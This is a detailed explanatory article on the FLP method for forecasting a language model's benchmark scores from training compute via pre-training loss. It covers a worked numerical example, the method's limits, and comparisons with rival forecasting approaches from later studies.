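# The FLP method: forecasting a language model's benchmark scores from compute through pre-training loss

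## How the method turns a compute budget into a benchmark score

FLP, short for "FLOPs to Loss to Performance", is a method for forecasting a large language model's scores on standard tests before its developer trains it. Chen, Huang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Amazon proposed it in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2024; final version April 2025). It is part of research on scaling laws, in which researchers train a series of small models, measure how they improve with size, and extend the trend to a much larger one. With FLP, the developer first uses the amount of computation in the training budget to forecast the large model's average error in predicting text, then uses that error to forecast the test score.

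Developers want such forecasts because mistakes are expensive. They can usually afford to train a very large model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, so they have to settle its size and data beforehand. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run of frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company trained several small models on each candidate mixture of data and used the results to predict how a large model would do on that mixture. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) adds a safety reason, that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment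 and deployment.

### Loss, compute and the chance level

During pre-training a language model works through a large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its pre-training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token *t* | the tokens before it)

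Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A loss of 2.40 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 9%, and a loss of 2.10 means about 12%, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues measure the loss on text held out of training from five domains: mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web text.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training uses. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token the model processes, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 1.26 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 5.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Chen and colleagues, who leave out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, report 5.09 × 10²² for their own model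 of that size. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly ten thousand times more.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Its chance level is the score expected from random guessing. This is 25 out of 100 on four-option tests such as RACE, which covers reading comprehension, and 0 on TriviaQA, where the model must write out its answers to trivia questions.

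### Why small models yield so few usable scores

Loss falls smoothly as compute rises. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) tracked such trends across as many as seven orders of magnitude and saw no sign of a break at the upper end. They also warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

Many benchmark scores seem to rise abruptly as compute increases. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which models score near chance up to some amount of compute and well above it afterwards. That amount varies by task and, within a task, by model family. On a test of simple arithmetic, scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for OpenAI's GPT-3 models but only at 10²³ for Google's LaMDA models. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with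 around 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model beat chance until one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

This leaves a forecaster short of data. A score of 25 on a four-option test can't be used to predict how fast scores will rise once they start to. If each finished model supplies one point, ten informative points require ten models trained past the threshold where scores beat chance, which takes more than ten times the threshold compute. Chen and colleagues trained twelve sampling models, small models used only to supply data for the forecast, with between 43 million and 3 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, it took around 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to beat chance, which left three points for fitting a curve.

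### The two premises

FLP gets around the shortage of informative small models by predicting loss first. It assumes that loss follows a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion. Loss doesn't flatten out the way benchmark scores do at chance level, so every small model provides information about the trend, including those that fail the benchmark completely.

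It also assumes that models with equal loss score about equally, whatever their size or training time. Chen and colleagues took this premise from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who observed the pattern in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* among models that shared their training data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern, though other studies dispute it.

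The premise could easily have been false. A benchmark score depends on the probabilities a model gives to particular answers, while the loss is an average over every token across all kinds of documents, and Du and colleagues note that the two need not move together. Two models could have the same loss even though one is better at code and the other at history. Training both on the same data removes the most obvious cause of such a difference, but doesn't guarantee that their benchmark scores will match.

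### Stage 1: from compute to loss

The formula for the first stage is

L(C) = (C / C_N)^α

where C is compute and the fit supplies the two constants. The exponent α is negative, so that loss falls as compute grows. C_N is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope α, ln L = α (ln C − ln C_N), which is why scaling plots usually have logarithmic axes.

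The formula's only input is compute, but the same budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, and the two will generally end at different losses. The formula therefore applies only under a fixed rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens. Chen and colleagues trained each sampling model on roughly 180 tokens per parameter, the ratio they had chosen for their 7-billion-parameter target model.

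Each sampling model contributes one point to this stage, from its final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model). Using checkpoints from the middle of training would take no extra training compute, but it would bias the fit because of the learning rate, which sets how large a correction each training step makes to the parameters. Developers commonly lower the learning rate along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned end of the run. Halfway through, the rate is still high, and the model's loss is worse than the same compute would have achieved on a schedule built to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this effect and argued that it had misled Kaplan and colleagues, whose use of intermediate losses made training on less data look less effective than it is. Other schedules can avoid the problem. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training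 Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a constant learning rate with a cooldown (a period of lowering the rate) at the end does as well as the cosine. A developer who trains that way could branch several cooldowns off one long run and get several finished models for little more compute than one requires.

### Stage 2: from loss to score

The second formula is a straight line,

P(L) = w0 + w1·L

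where P is the benchmark score and w1 is negative. Chen and colleagues chose a line because, when they plotted the scores of their above-chance checkpoints against loss, the trend was roughly linear on every benchmark.

The method also draws data from unfinished models. This causes no bias as long as the equal-loss premise holds, because the formula relates score to loss and does not include compute. A mid-run checkpoint has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute, but its score is correspondingly lower, so it should fall on the same line as a finished model with the same loss. Chen and colleagues save a checkpoint at every thirtieth of a training run and keep it only if the training loss, rounded to two decimals, has improved. They then measure its score and held-out loss, and drop it unless the score is at least 5 points above chance.

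With checkpoints, one run can supply up to thirty data points instead of one. These provide less information than thirty separate models would, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training, including its accidents. The 5-point rule also leaves nothing to fit when every sampling model scores at chance, as happened with MMLU. None of the models up to 3 billion parameters did better than guessing, so Chen and colleagues had to use checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast a 13-billion-parameter one.

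### A worked example

This example uses the compute figures of the models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained. Everything else is made up, including the benchmark, a four-option test on which random guessing scores 25 on average.

Suppose the 1-billion model finishes with a loss of 2.40 after 9.76 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the 3-billion model with 2.10 after 9.63 × 10²¹. The exponent is the change in log loss divided by the change in log compute:

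α = ln(2.10 / 2.40) / ln(9.63 × 10²¹ / 9.76 × 10²⁰) = −0.1335 / 2.289 ≈ −0.058

C_N then comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁷. The exponent of −0.058 is realistic. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.050 and 0.057 under two ways of accounting for compute; their exponents are positive because they wrote the fraction the other way up. With an exponent of −0.058, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about an eighth. The target model gets 5.09 × 10²² FLOPs, 5.29 times as much as the 3-billion-parameter model, so its forecast loss is 2.10 × 5.29^(−0.058), or about 1.91.

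Now suppose the two small models score 30 and 45. Their scores differ by 15 points and their losses by 0.30, so the slope is −50, and the line through both models is P = 150 − 50L. At the forecast loss (1.906 before rounding), the predicted score is 54.7.

A real fit would use all twelve final losses in stage 1 and many checkpoints in stage 2, though those checkpoints might come from only a few models. With these numbers, only the last checkpoint of the 1-billion model clears the cut-off at 30, and only just, because the earlier ones have higher losses and lower scores. All the other points on the line come from the 3-billion model.

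The percentage error grows from the loss forecast to the score forecast. If the true loss differs from the forecast by 2%, or 0.038, then with a slope of −50 the score forecast is off by 1.9 points, about 3.5% of the forecast score. The multiplier is the size of w1 times L, divided by P, which is 1.74 here. It is larger for scores near chance. At a loss of 2.40 and a score of 30 it is 4, so a 2% error in the loss would become an 8% error in the score.

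### Where the formulas stop making sense

Both formulas return a number for any input, and some of the results are absurd. The table uses the example's constants over a wider range of compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | For comparison | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | smallest sampling model | 3.80 | −40 |
| 9.76 × 10²⁰ | 1-billion model | 2.40 | 30 |
| 9.63 × 10²¹ | 3-billion model | 2.10 | 45 |
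| 5.09 × 10²² | 7-billion target model | 1.91 | 54.7 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | largest Llama 3 model | 1.30 | 85 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁷ | about six times Grok 4 | 1.00 | 100 |

The line gives scores below chance at any loss above 2.50, and negative scores above 3.00. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the below-chance forecasts and reasonably set them aside, because the method is meant to forecast models larger than the sampling models. The low-loss end is more of a problem for forecasters, since larger models tend to have lower losses. The line reaches 100 at a loss of 1.00 and keeps rising as loss falls further. An S-shaped curve, which Meta used to convert loss to a score for Llama 3, avoids the problem by levelling off at both ends, but it is harder to fit from few points.

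The power law has a similar defect, because it lets the loss fall towards zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their own trends must eventually level off for this reason. Hoffmann and colleagues included a minimum loss in their formula and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. OpenAI also included one when forecasting GPT-4's loss, using L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the minimum.

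The omission matters more the further the forecast extends. As an example, assume a floor of 1.69, although the true value varies with the text and the tokenizer. If OpenAI's form is fitted to the same two losses with this floor, the forecast loss for the 7-billion model rises from 1.91 to 1.97 and the score drops from about 55 to about 52. The two laws agree exactly on the sampling models, but at the compute of the largest Llama 3 model the law with the floor gives a score of 63 and the law without it gives 85. The straight line from loss to score also looks doubtful at that range, since a loss that can never go below 1.69 would keep the score below 66. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that close to the floor even a small reduction in loss might bring a large gain in ability, in which case the line would have to steepen.

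The largest models may already be in that region. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the floor for recent text at 0.317 nats per byte, a different unit from loss per token. The best model it measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, only about 5% higher. Even with a floor, forecasts far beyond the fitted compute range can be inaccurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes a floor, to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute. Its predictions were less accurate on those runs than within the fitted range, and they got worse as the gap in compute grew.

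## The authors' own forecasting trials

Chen and colleagues tested FLP on much smaller increases in scale than the one from a 3-billion-parameter model to the largest Llama 3. They used their twelve sampling models to forecast the scores of two target models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and trained both targets to check the forecasts. All fourteen models were trained on RedPajama, an open collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens from web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange posts.

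The trial covered six benchmarks. RACE, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage) are multiple-choice tests with four options. TriviaQA, BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and HumanEval (programming problems) require written answers, so their chance level is zero. The HumanEval score was pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works.

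### Accuracy on the two targets

FLP's forecasts were within 5% of the actual score on all six benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter model and within 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model. These errors are relative to the actual score, so a 5% error on a score of 60 is 3 points.

Relative error makes forecasts look better on four-option tests, because guessing alone scores 25 points. At a score of 50, a 5% error is 2.5 points, which is a tenth of the model's 25-point gain over guessing.

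The trials produced twelve score forecasts, six for each of two target models. All six forecasts for a model depend on a single forecast of its loss, so the twelve results are not independent, and the evidence that the first stage works comes from only two models.

The second stage is fitted to more data. On average, its straight lines from loss to score accounted for 93% of the variation in the scores they were fitted to (R²). Chen and colleagues also tried S-shaped curves but dropped them because they predicted less well. If they judged this on the two target models, the reported errors are somewhat too low, since a real forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing those models' scores.

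### How far the forecasts reached, and what they cost

The 7-billion-parameter model used 5.3 times as much compute as the largest sampling model, and the 13-billion-parameter model 10.3 times as much. These extrapolations are modest compared with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, which relied on models trained with a thousand times less compute than GPT-4.

The sampling models also took a lot of compute. The figures Chen and colleagues give for each model add up to 1.15 × 10²² FLOPs for all twelve, about 23% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter run and 12% of that used for the 13-billion-parameter run. The 3-billion-parameter model alone accounts for 84% of the total. A developer who used 12% of Grok 4's compute on sampling models would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

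The larger error on the 13-billion model has two possible causes, its greater size and its lower ratio of training tokens to parameters. FLP's first formula assumes that this ratio is fixed, but both targets trained on 1.258 trillion tokens. The 7-billion model therefore had about 180 tokens per parameter, in line with the sampling models, while the 13-billion model had only about 97. Matching the ratio would have required some 2.3 trillion tokens, nearly twice what RedPajama holds.

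The changed ratio probably added little error. At 180 tokens per parameter, these models use far more data than is optimal for their compute, so a model with 97 should end with a slightly lower loss than the power law predicts. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, gives a difference of only about 0.1%. The longer extrapolation more likely caused the larger error, though with one model at each distance it could also be chance.

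### Whether the loss step is needed

For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried a direct method, which goes from compute to score in one formula:

P(C) = (C / C_M)^α

Here α is positive, and both constants come from fitting the same sampling models. This curve matched the sampling models' scores better than FLP did, but its forecasts for the two targets were worse on every benchmark. The authors think this happened because too few of the sampling models had reached the phase in which scores climb quickly.

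They also argue more generally for two stages. The same compute can produce different scores, depending on model size, the number of tokens and the learning-rate schedule, so they consider a direct formula unreliable and rely on the equal-loss premise instead.

The problem with this argument is that FLP also starts from compute. If two planned models have the same compute but will end at different losses, FLP's first formula predicts the same loss for both, so its second formula predicts the same score. FLP avoids this problem by fixing the token-to-parameter ratio, but a direct method can do the same.

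Once the ratio is fixed, FLP's two formulas combine into one function of compute:

P(C) = w0 + w1 · (C / C_N)^α

This is a direct formula, and with the same constants it gives the same forecasts as FLP. Chen and colleagues present their baseline as evidence that combining the two formulas falls short, but the baseline is a different curve. It has no w0, so its score must start from zero and grow in proportion to a power of compute.

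The made-up benchmark from the worked example shows how much the curve matters. In that example, the 1-billion model scores 30 and the 3-billion model scores 45. Suppose the ten smaller models all score 25.

| Formula | Sampling models used | Forecast for the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | all twelve | about 36 |
| Plain power law | the two above chance | about 60 |
| FLP, or its two formulas combined | losses and scores of the two above chance | 54.7 |

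The fit uses least squares on the logarithms. In the first row, the ten chance-level scores flatten the curve so much that the forecast for the 7-billion model is below the 3-billion model's actual score. The baseline in the real trial seems to have had the same problem, since it matches the small models well, which suggests that the fit included their chance-level scores.

The loss step helps by letting FLP use more data. The combined formula has three free constants, because w1 and C_N merge into one. On most benchmarks, only about three sampling models scored above chance, so a direct fit would pass through all three points, and any noise in them would affect the forecast. FLP can estimate the exponent from the losses of all twelve models and the other two constants from dozens of intermediate checkpoints. A direct fit can't safely use those checkpoints, because unfinished models score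 too low for their compute.

FLP's lead over the baseline must therefore come largely from the extra data and the better-shaped curve. Fitting the combined formula to the final scores alone, or running FLP without intermediate checkpoints, could separate the two effects, but the published comparisons include neither test.

### Whether the direct baseline was a strong one

Later work suggests that the plain power law was a weak forecasting method. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that such a curve can bend only one way, but scores on HellaSwag and an easier set of ARC questions curved upwards at low compute and flattened at high compute. They subtracted the chance level from the scores, left out models less than 5 points above it, and fitted a power law to the logarithm of the remaining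 score. In their tests, this direct method forecast better than two-stage methods, including one that fitted a straight line from loss to score.

Chen and colleagues did try a second direct formula, which they took from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. It also did worse than FLP on every benchmark, and its forecasts for HumanEval and TriviaQA were very unstable, which they put down to a lack of data. However, the formula they print is

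log P(C) = (C / C_M)^α

and OpenAI's has a minus sign in front of the logarithm. The sign makes a large difference. In OpenAI's version, minus the logarithm of the pass rate shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so the pass rate levels off at 100%. Without the sign, the formula can't describe a score written as a fraction at all, because the logarithm of a fraction is negative and the right-hand side is always positive. With scores written as percentages it works, but a rising curve then has no ceiling. The missing sign may be a misprint. If it was also missing from the fit, the trial says little about OpenAI's method.

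Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give some reason to expect the correct version to suit HumanEval as scored here. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, with few attempts per problem, a law of this type needed an additional constant for errors that more compute would not remove. At about 100 attempts that constant was effectively zero, and a pure power law was enough.

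### Forecasts for mixed training data

The main trial used a single mix of training data, but developers also have to choose the mix, and average loss can mislead them. For example, adding code to the training data may lower a model's loss on code and raise it on general text, leaving the average unchanged.

FLP-M, the extension of FLP to mixed data, forecasts a separate loss for each of the five held-out domains and predicts the benchmark score from all five. Chen and colleagues tried it on mixtures of two sources, general text from a filtered web collection called DCLM and code from The Stack v2. If G is the compute spent on general text and K the compute spent on code, the forecast loss in each domain is

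L = A · (G + K)^a · G^b · K^c

with different constants for each domain. (The original has six constants, but three of them only set the overall scale and merge into A.) They compared this formula with three simpler ones. The errors below are average relative errors in the forecast losses.

| Formula for the loss | Average error | With no code (K = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A · (G + K)^a | 0.029 | finite |
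| A · G^b · K^c | 0.026 | breaks down |
| (u·G + v·K)^a | 0.017 | finite |
| A · (G + K)^a · G^b · K^c (chosen) | 0.014 | breaks down |

The first formula does not account for the mixture, and its errors were high in some domains, notably code. The chosen formula had errors within 2.5% in most domains. But for the average loss over all domains, the more complex formulas could predict less accurately than total compute alone.

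The chosen formula fails when K is zero, because K^c, and therefore the forecast loss, is then either zero or infinite, depending on the sign of c. Real models trained without added code, including six of the sampling models, have a positive, finite loss. To include those six in the fit, a forecaster would have to replace the zero with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the constants. The third formula avoids this problem, and its average error is only 0.003 higher.

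For the second stage, Chen and colleagues replaced the straight line with a small neural network that takes the five losses as inputs, passes them through a hidden layer of three units and returns a score. The network has 22 adjustable parameters, compared with six for a linear formula with the same inputs.

### Results of the mixture trial

There were 37 sampling models. Thirty-six of them covered six sizes, from 120 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained with 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% code. The other had 3 billion parameters and was trained with 30% code. Based on the main trial's compute figures, training all 37 would take about 40% as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter run.

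The targets were five 3-billion-parameter models, one for each of the other shares of code, and a 7-billion-parameter model with 30% code. The five smaller targets were no larger than the largest sampling model, so they tested whether FLP-M can forecast the effect of a new mixture without extrapolating in size. The 7-billion model tested extrapolation in size, but it used the same mixture as the 3-billion sampling model. No target combined a larger size with a new mixture, which is the forecast a developer would most want.

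On most benchmarks, FLP-M's errors were within 10%, and it did better than plain FLP using the average loss. TriviaQA was the exception, with errors of 20 to 30%. Chen and colleagues attribute these larger errors to the gap between their 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. Scores rose from below 12 for models under 1 billion parameters to above 28 at 3 billion. They had no sampling models in between and suggest training several.

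Errors in the loss forecasts may also have contributed, because a steep rise in scores magnifies them. The exponent in the worked example would imply that the loss falls by about an eighth while the score rises from 12 to 28. In that case, each 1% error in the loss becomes an error of about 4% in the score.

In a separate test of the second stage, Chen and colleagues used the target models' actual losses instead of forecast ones. The network predicted scores better than a linear formula with the same inputs, and both did far better than a formula that went directly from compute to score. The network and the linear formula had an advantage over the direct formula, however, because they used losses that can be measured only after a model is trained, while the direct formula used only compute.

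Chen and colleagues also used FLP-M to choose a data mixture for 1-billion-parameter models. They forecast scores for mixtures containing 0% to 50% code, in steps of one percentage point. The forecast score peaked at 1% code on RACE and at 22% on ARC. They then trained one model with 1% code and another with 22%, and each beat the six existing 1-billion-parameter models on the benchmark its mixture was chosen for.

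The ARC result is more convincing than the RACE result. The 1% code chosen for RACE is the smallest non-zero share they considered, next to the point where the loss formula breaks down, so the peak may partly be a product of the formula. The new model scored higher than those with 0 and 10% code, but the comparison is between single training runs, so the difference could be luck.

Plain FLP is the better choice for a developer who has already chosen a data mixture. When Chen and colleagues applied FLP-M to the models of the main trial, which all had the same training data, it forecast the targets poorly, and plain FLP was significantly more accurate. With a fixed mixture, the five domain losses fall nearly together, so knowing all five adds little to knowing their average. FLP-M also requires predicting five losses instead of one, each with its own error, and a network with nearly identical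 inputs can easily overfit to chance features of the sampling models.

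## Tests by other researchers: rival forecasts, re-analyses and models with equal loss

In the original trials, FLP beat a formula that predicted benchmark scores directly from compute but fit them poorly. Later studies compared forecasts of this kind with stronger rivals, checked how many benchmarks follow a smooth trend, and looked for models with the same loss but different abilities.

### A direct law that beat two-stage forecasts

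Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The largest models had 17 billion parameters and trained on about 350 billion tokens. Their direct law is

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is compute, A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark, and Q is the score rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. On a four-option test, a raw score of 40 becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2.

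The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as compute grows, so Q approaches 1. If α is 0.301, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q and so replaces Q with its square root. Starting at 0.04, Q would rise to 0.20, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.82 over four such increases. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so two constants are enough to produce an S-shaped curve.

To compare the methods, Krajewski and colleagues fitted each one to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The two-stage methods predicted scores from loss using either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. A second direct method, the broken power law, has six constants and allows the trend to bend at one point.

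| Method | Mean relative error | Mean error in points | R² on the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Broken power law | 2.7% | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve | 6.4% | 4.7 | 0.974 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage errors to compounding, in which the second stage magnifies the first stage's mistakes. They add that the two-stage formulas often fitted the smaller models better than the direct formulas did. On average, though, their results show the two-stage formulas fitting worse, so another possible cause is that the curves had the wrong shape. Giving the second stage the large models' actual losses would help to separate the two explanations, because if the errors stayed large, the first stage could not be causing them.

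The comparison also seems to have covered fewer benchmarks than the paper implies. Elsewhere in it, Krajewski and colleagues report the direct law's errors on twelve benchmarks, and these average 4.7%, not 2.0%. The 2.0% figure exactly matches the average for five multiple-choice tests among the twelve (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). On the other seven, which include mathematics and programming, the direct law's errors average 6.7% and reach 13.4% on one programming test. The paper gives no matching two-stage averages for those seven. On the five multiple-choice tests, the standard deviation of the straight-line method's errors is larger than their mean, so one or two tests may account for most of its higher average error.

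The comparison did not include FLP. Krajewski and colleagues describe no use of intermediate checkpoints, and their plots show only final ones, so their two-stage methods lacked the extra data that probably gives FLP much of its advantage. They also had dozens of finished models to fit, while Chen and colleagues had about three above chance on most benchmarks. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the compute cut-off, the direct law stayed accurate over a wider range than the two-stage methods did, but again without intermediate checkpoints. A developer with many finished models above chance has good reason to try the direct law first, but the comparison does not show which method is better for a developer with only three.

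The Apple results do weaken one argument for the loss step, that the same compute can give different scores. Krajewski and colleagues handled this with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

They held back every run above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per parameter, a ratio close to the 180 in FLP's trials. The formula's mean relative error on those runs was 6.4%.

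### Measures closer to the test than general loss

FLP's middle step is the loss on general text, which has no special connection to any benchmark. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 also had two stages, but its middle step was the probability that a model gives to the correct answers. The first stage related compute to the negative log-likelihood of those answers, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. The second stage converted that likelihood to accuracy along an S-shaped curve, and added Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute. On the harder ARC questions, the forecast was only slightly below the actual score of the largest Llama 3 model, which had 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the first stage.

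Chen and colleagues tried this approach on their own models, and its forecasts were less accurate than FLP's. They think this is because Meta had far more data points for the second stage, while their own sampling models used too little compute to provide many informative ones. This is plausible, because low-scoring models provide little information about where an S-shaped curve will level off. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, used about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, so Meta's second stage had to extrapolate only about 45-fold in compute, rather than 3,800-fold. The comparison favours FLP for developers who have only small models, but it doesn't show that general loss is the better measure when data are plentiful.

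Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, also forecast scores from a predicted loss on the correct answer, but they predicted that loss using model size and training tokens as separate inputs. Training their "ladder" of small models took about 1% of the compute used for their two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests, the average error was 6.9 points.

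The likelihood of the correct answer works best as a measure when a test lists the options. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is unclear what to measure when a model must write its own answer or program. A programming problem, for instance, has many correct solutions, and a model may give a low probability to the one in the answer key but still be able to write another.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, propose a measure for such tasks. They give a model an expert's worked solution and record, at each token, quantities such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's next token is among its top few predictions. They then average these quantities, using weights that can favour rare tokens or points where the model's uncertainty is high. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial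 steps when it is given the earlier ones, so the measure provides some information even about a model that scores zero.

In one trial, Patel and colleagues extrapolated from early checkpoints of a training run to later ones, over an 18-fold range of compute. Forecasts from their measures had about half the error of the alternatives, which included forecasts from loss and from compute. Such a measure might help on benchmarks like MMLU, where none of FLP's small models beat chance. It requires a worked solution for each question, though another language model can write these. Forecasting along one training run is also a different task from forecasting for a larger model.

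### Forecasting groups of questions separately

A benchmark mixes questions that models learn at very different amounts of compute, which is a problem for any forecast based on average loss. Suppose one model gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both answers 0.3. Their average loss on the correct answers is the same, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.3. But if each model samples its answers from its probabilities, the first will get 50% right on average and the second 30%.

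Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, reduce this problem by grouping questions of similar difficulty. The team, at ByteDance, had each small model answer every question 100 times, and grouped the questions whose success rates changed in a similar way with model size. They then fitted a curve to each group:

y(C) = g + (1 − g) · e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score rises with compute, and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. Xu and colleagues dropped groups of questions without a usable trend, such as those that the small models still failed. They forecast the score on the remaining questions, then used a smooth curve calibrated on existing models to convert it to a score on the whole benchmark.

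With eight smaller models as data, they forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. Their method's average error was 1.55 points and its largest was 2.68. Their version of FLP had an average error of 5.29 points, and its largest error, 9.39, was on GSM8K. A direct formula without grouping averaged 3.10. The calibration step in their method can draw on outside models about as large as the target, which gives it information the other methods lack, but a simpler variant without that step still averaged 2.24.

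This is the most damaging direct comparison for FLP because the target was five times larger than any in the original trials. FLP may still be capable of better forecasts, since Xu and colleagues describe fitting the losses and scores of smaller models but don't mention intermediate checkpoints. The grouping method's lead also shrank on a mixture-of-experts model, a different architecture that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The grouping method's average error doubled to 3.11 points, and the tested version of FLP was more accurate on four benchmarks, including MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH.

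### How many benchmarks follow a smooth trend

All of these comparisons use benchmarks on which larger models do better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how common such benchmarks are by revisiting the 46 tasks in a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related models' scores to their loss on held-out text. For only 18 tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

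Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five kinds. Scores fell as loss improved on some tasks and changed direction on others. On the rest, scores showed no trend, were too noisy, or rose suddenly in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

Some of these failures matter more to FLP than others. FLP may still work on a task where scores rise suddenly, because it fits only models that already score above chance, and the trend after the rise may be regular. Its 5-point rule would also discard many models on a task where all of them are close to guessing. But the second formula can't fit a score that falls or changes direction as loss improves, and the method can't detect a change of direction that lies beyond the sampling models. FLP's six benchmarks all had roughly linear trends, so its trials provide little evidence about tasks of this kind. The 39% figure is a good reason to plot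 the data for each new benchmark before trusting a forecast, though it is not an estimate of FLP's success rate.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of held-out text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups' HellaSwag scores followed the same curve against loss. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4, but the C4 models did with loss measured on code.

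The likely reason is that RedPajama includes code. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily making it better at conversation, so a C4 model with an equally low loss on code will tend to be stronger in other ways. Plain FLP avoids this problem because its sampling models and targets all train on the same data. The finding rules out reusing a fitted line for a model with different training data, and it supports tracking several losses separately, as FLP-M does.

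Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three had noticeably different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study but rose steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular if tested with models that covered a wider range of losses.

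Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on data from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better ways of measuring and fitting could make forecasts more reliable.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Good evidence supports FLP's equal-loss premise for models that share their training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models trained under different strategies fell on a single curve. In the Apple experiments, loss on ordinary web text explained over 98% of the variation in scores on each of the five multiple-choice tests, about as much as the likelihood of the correct answer did.

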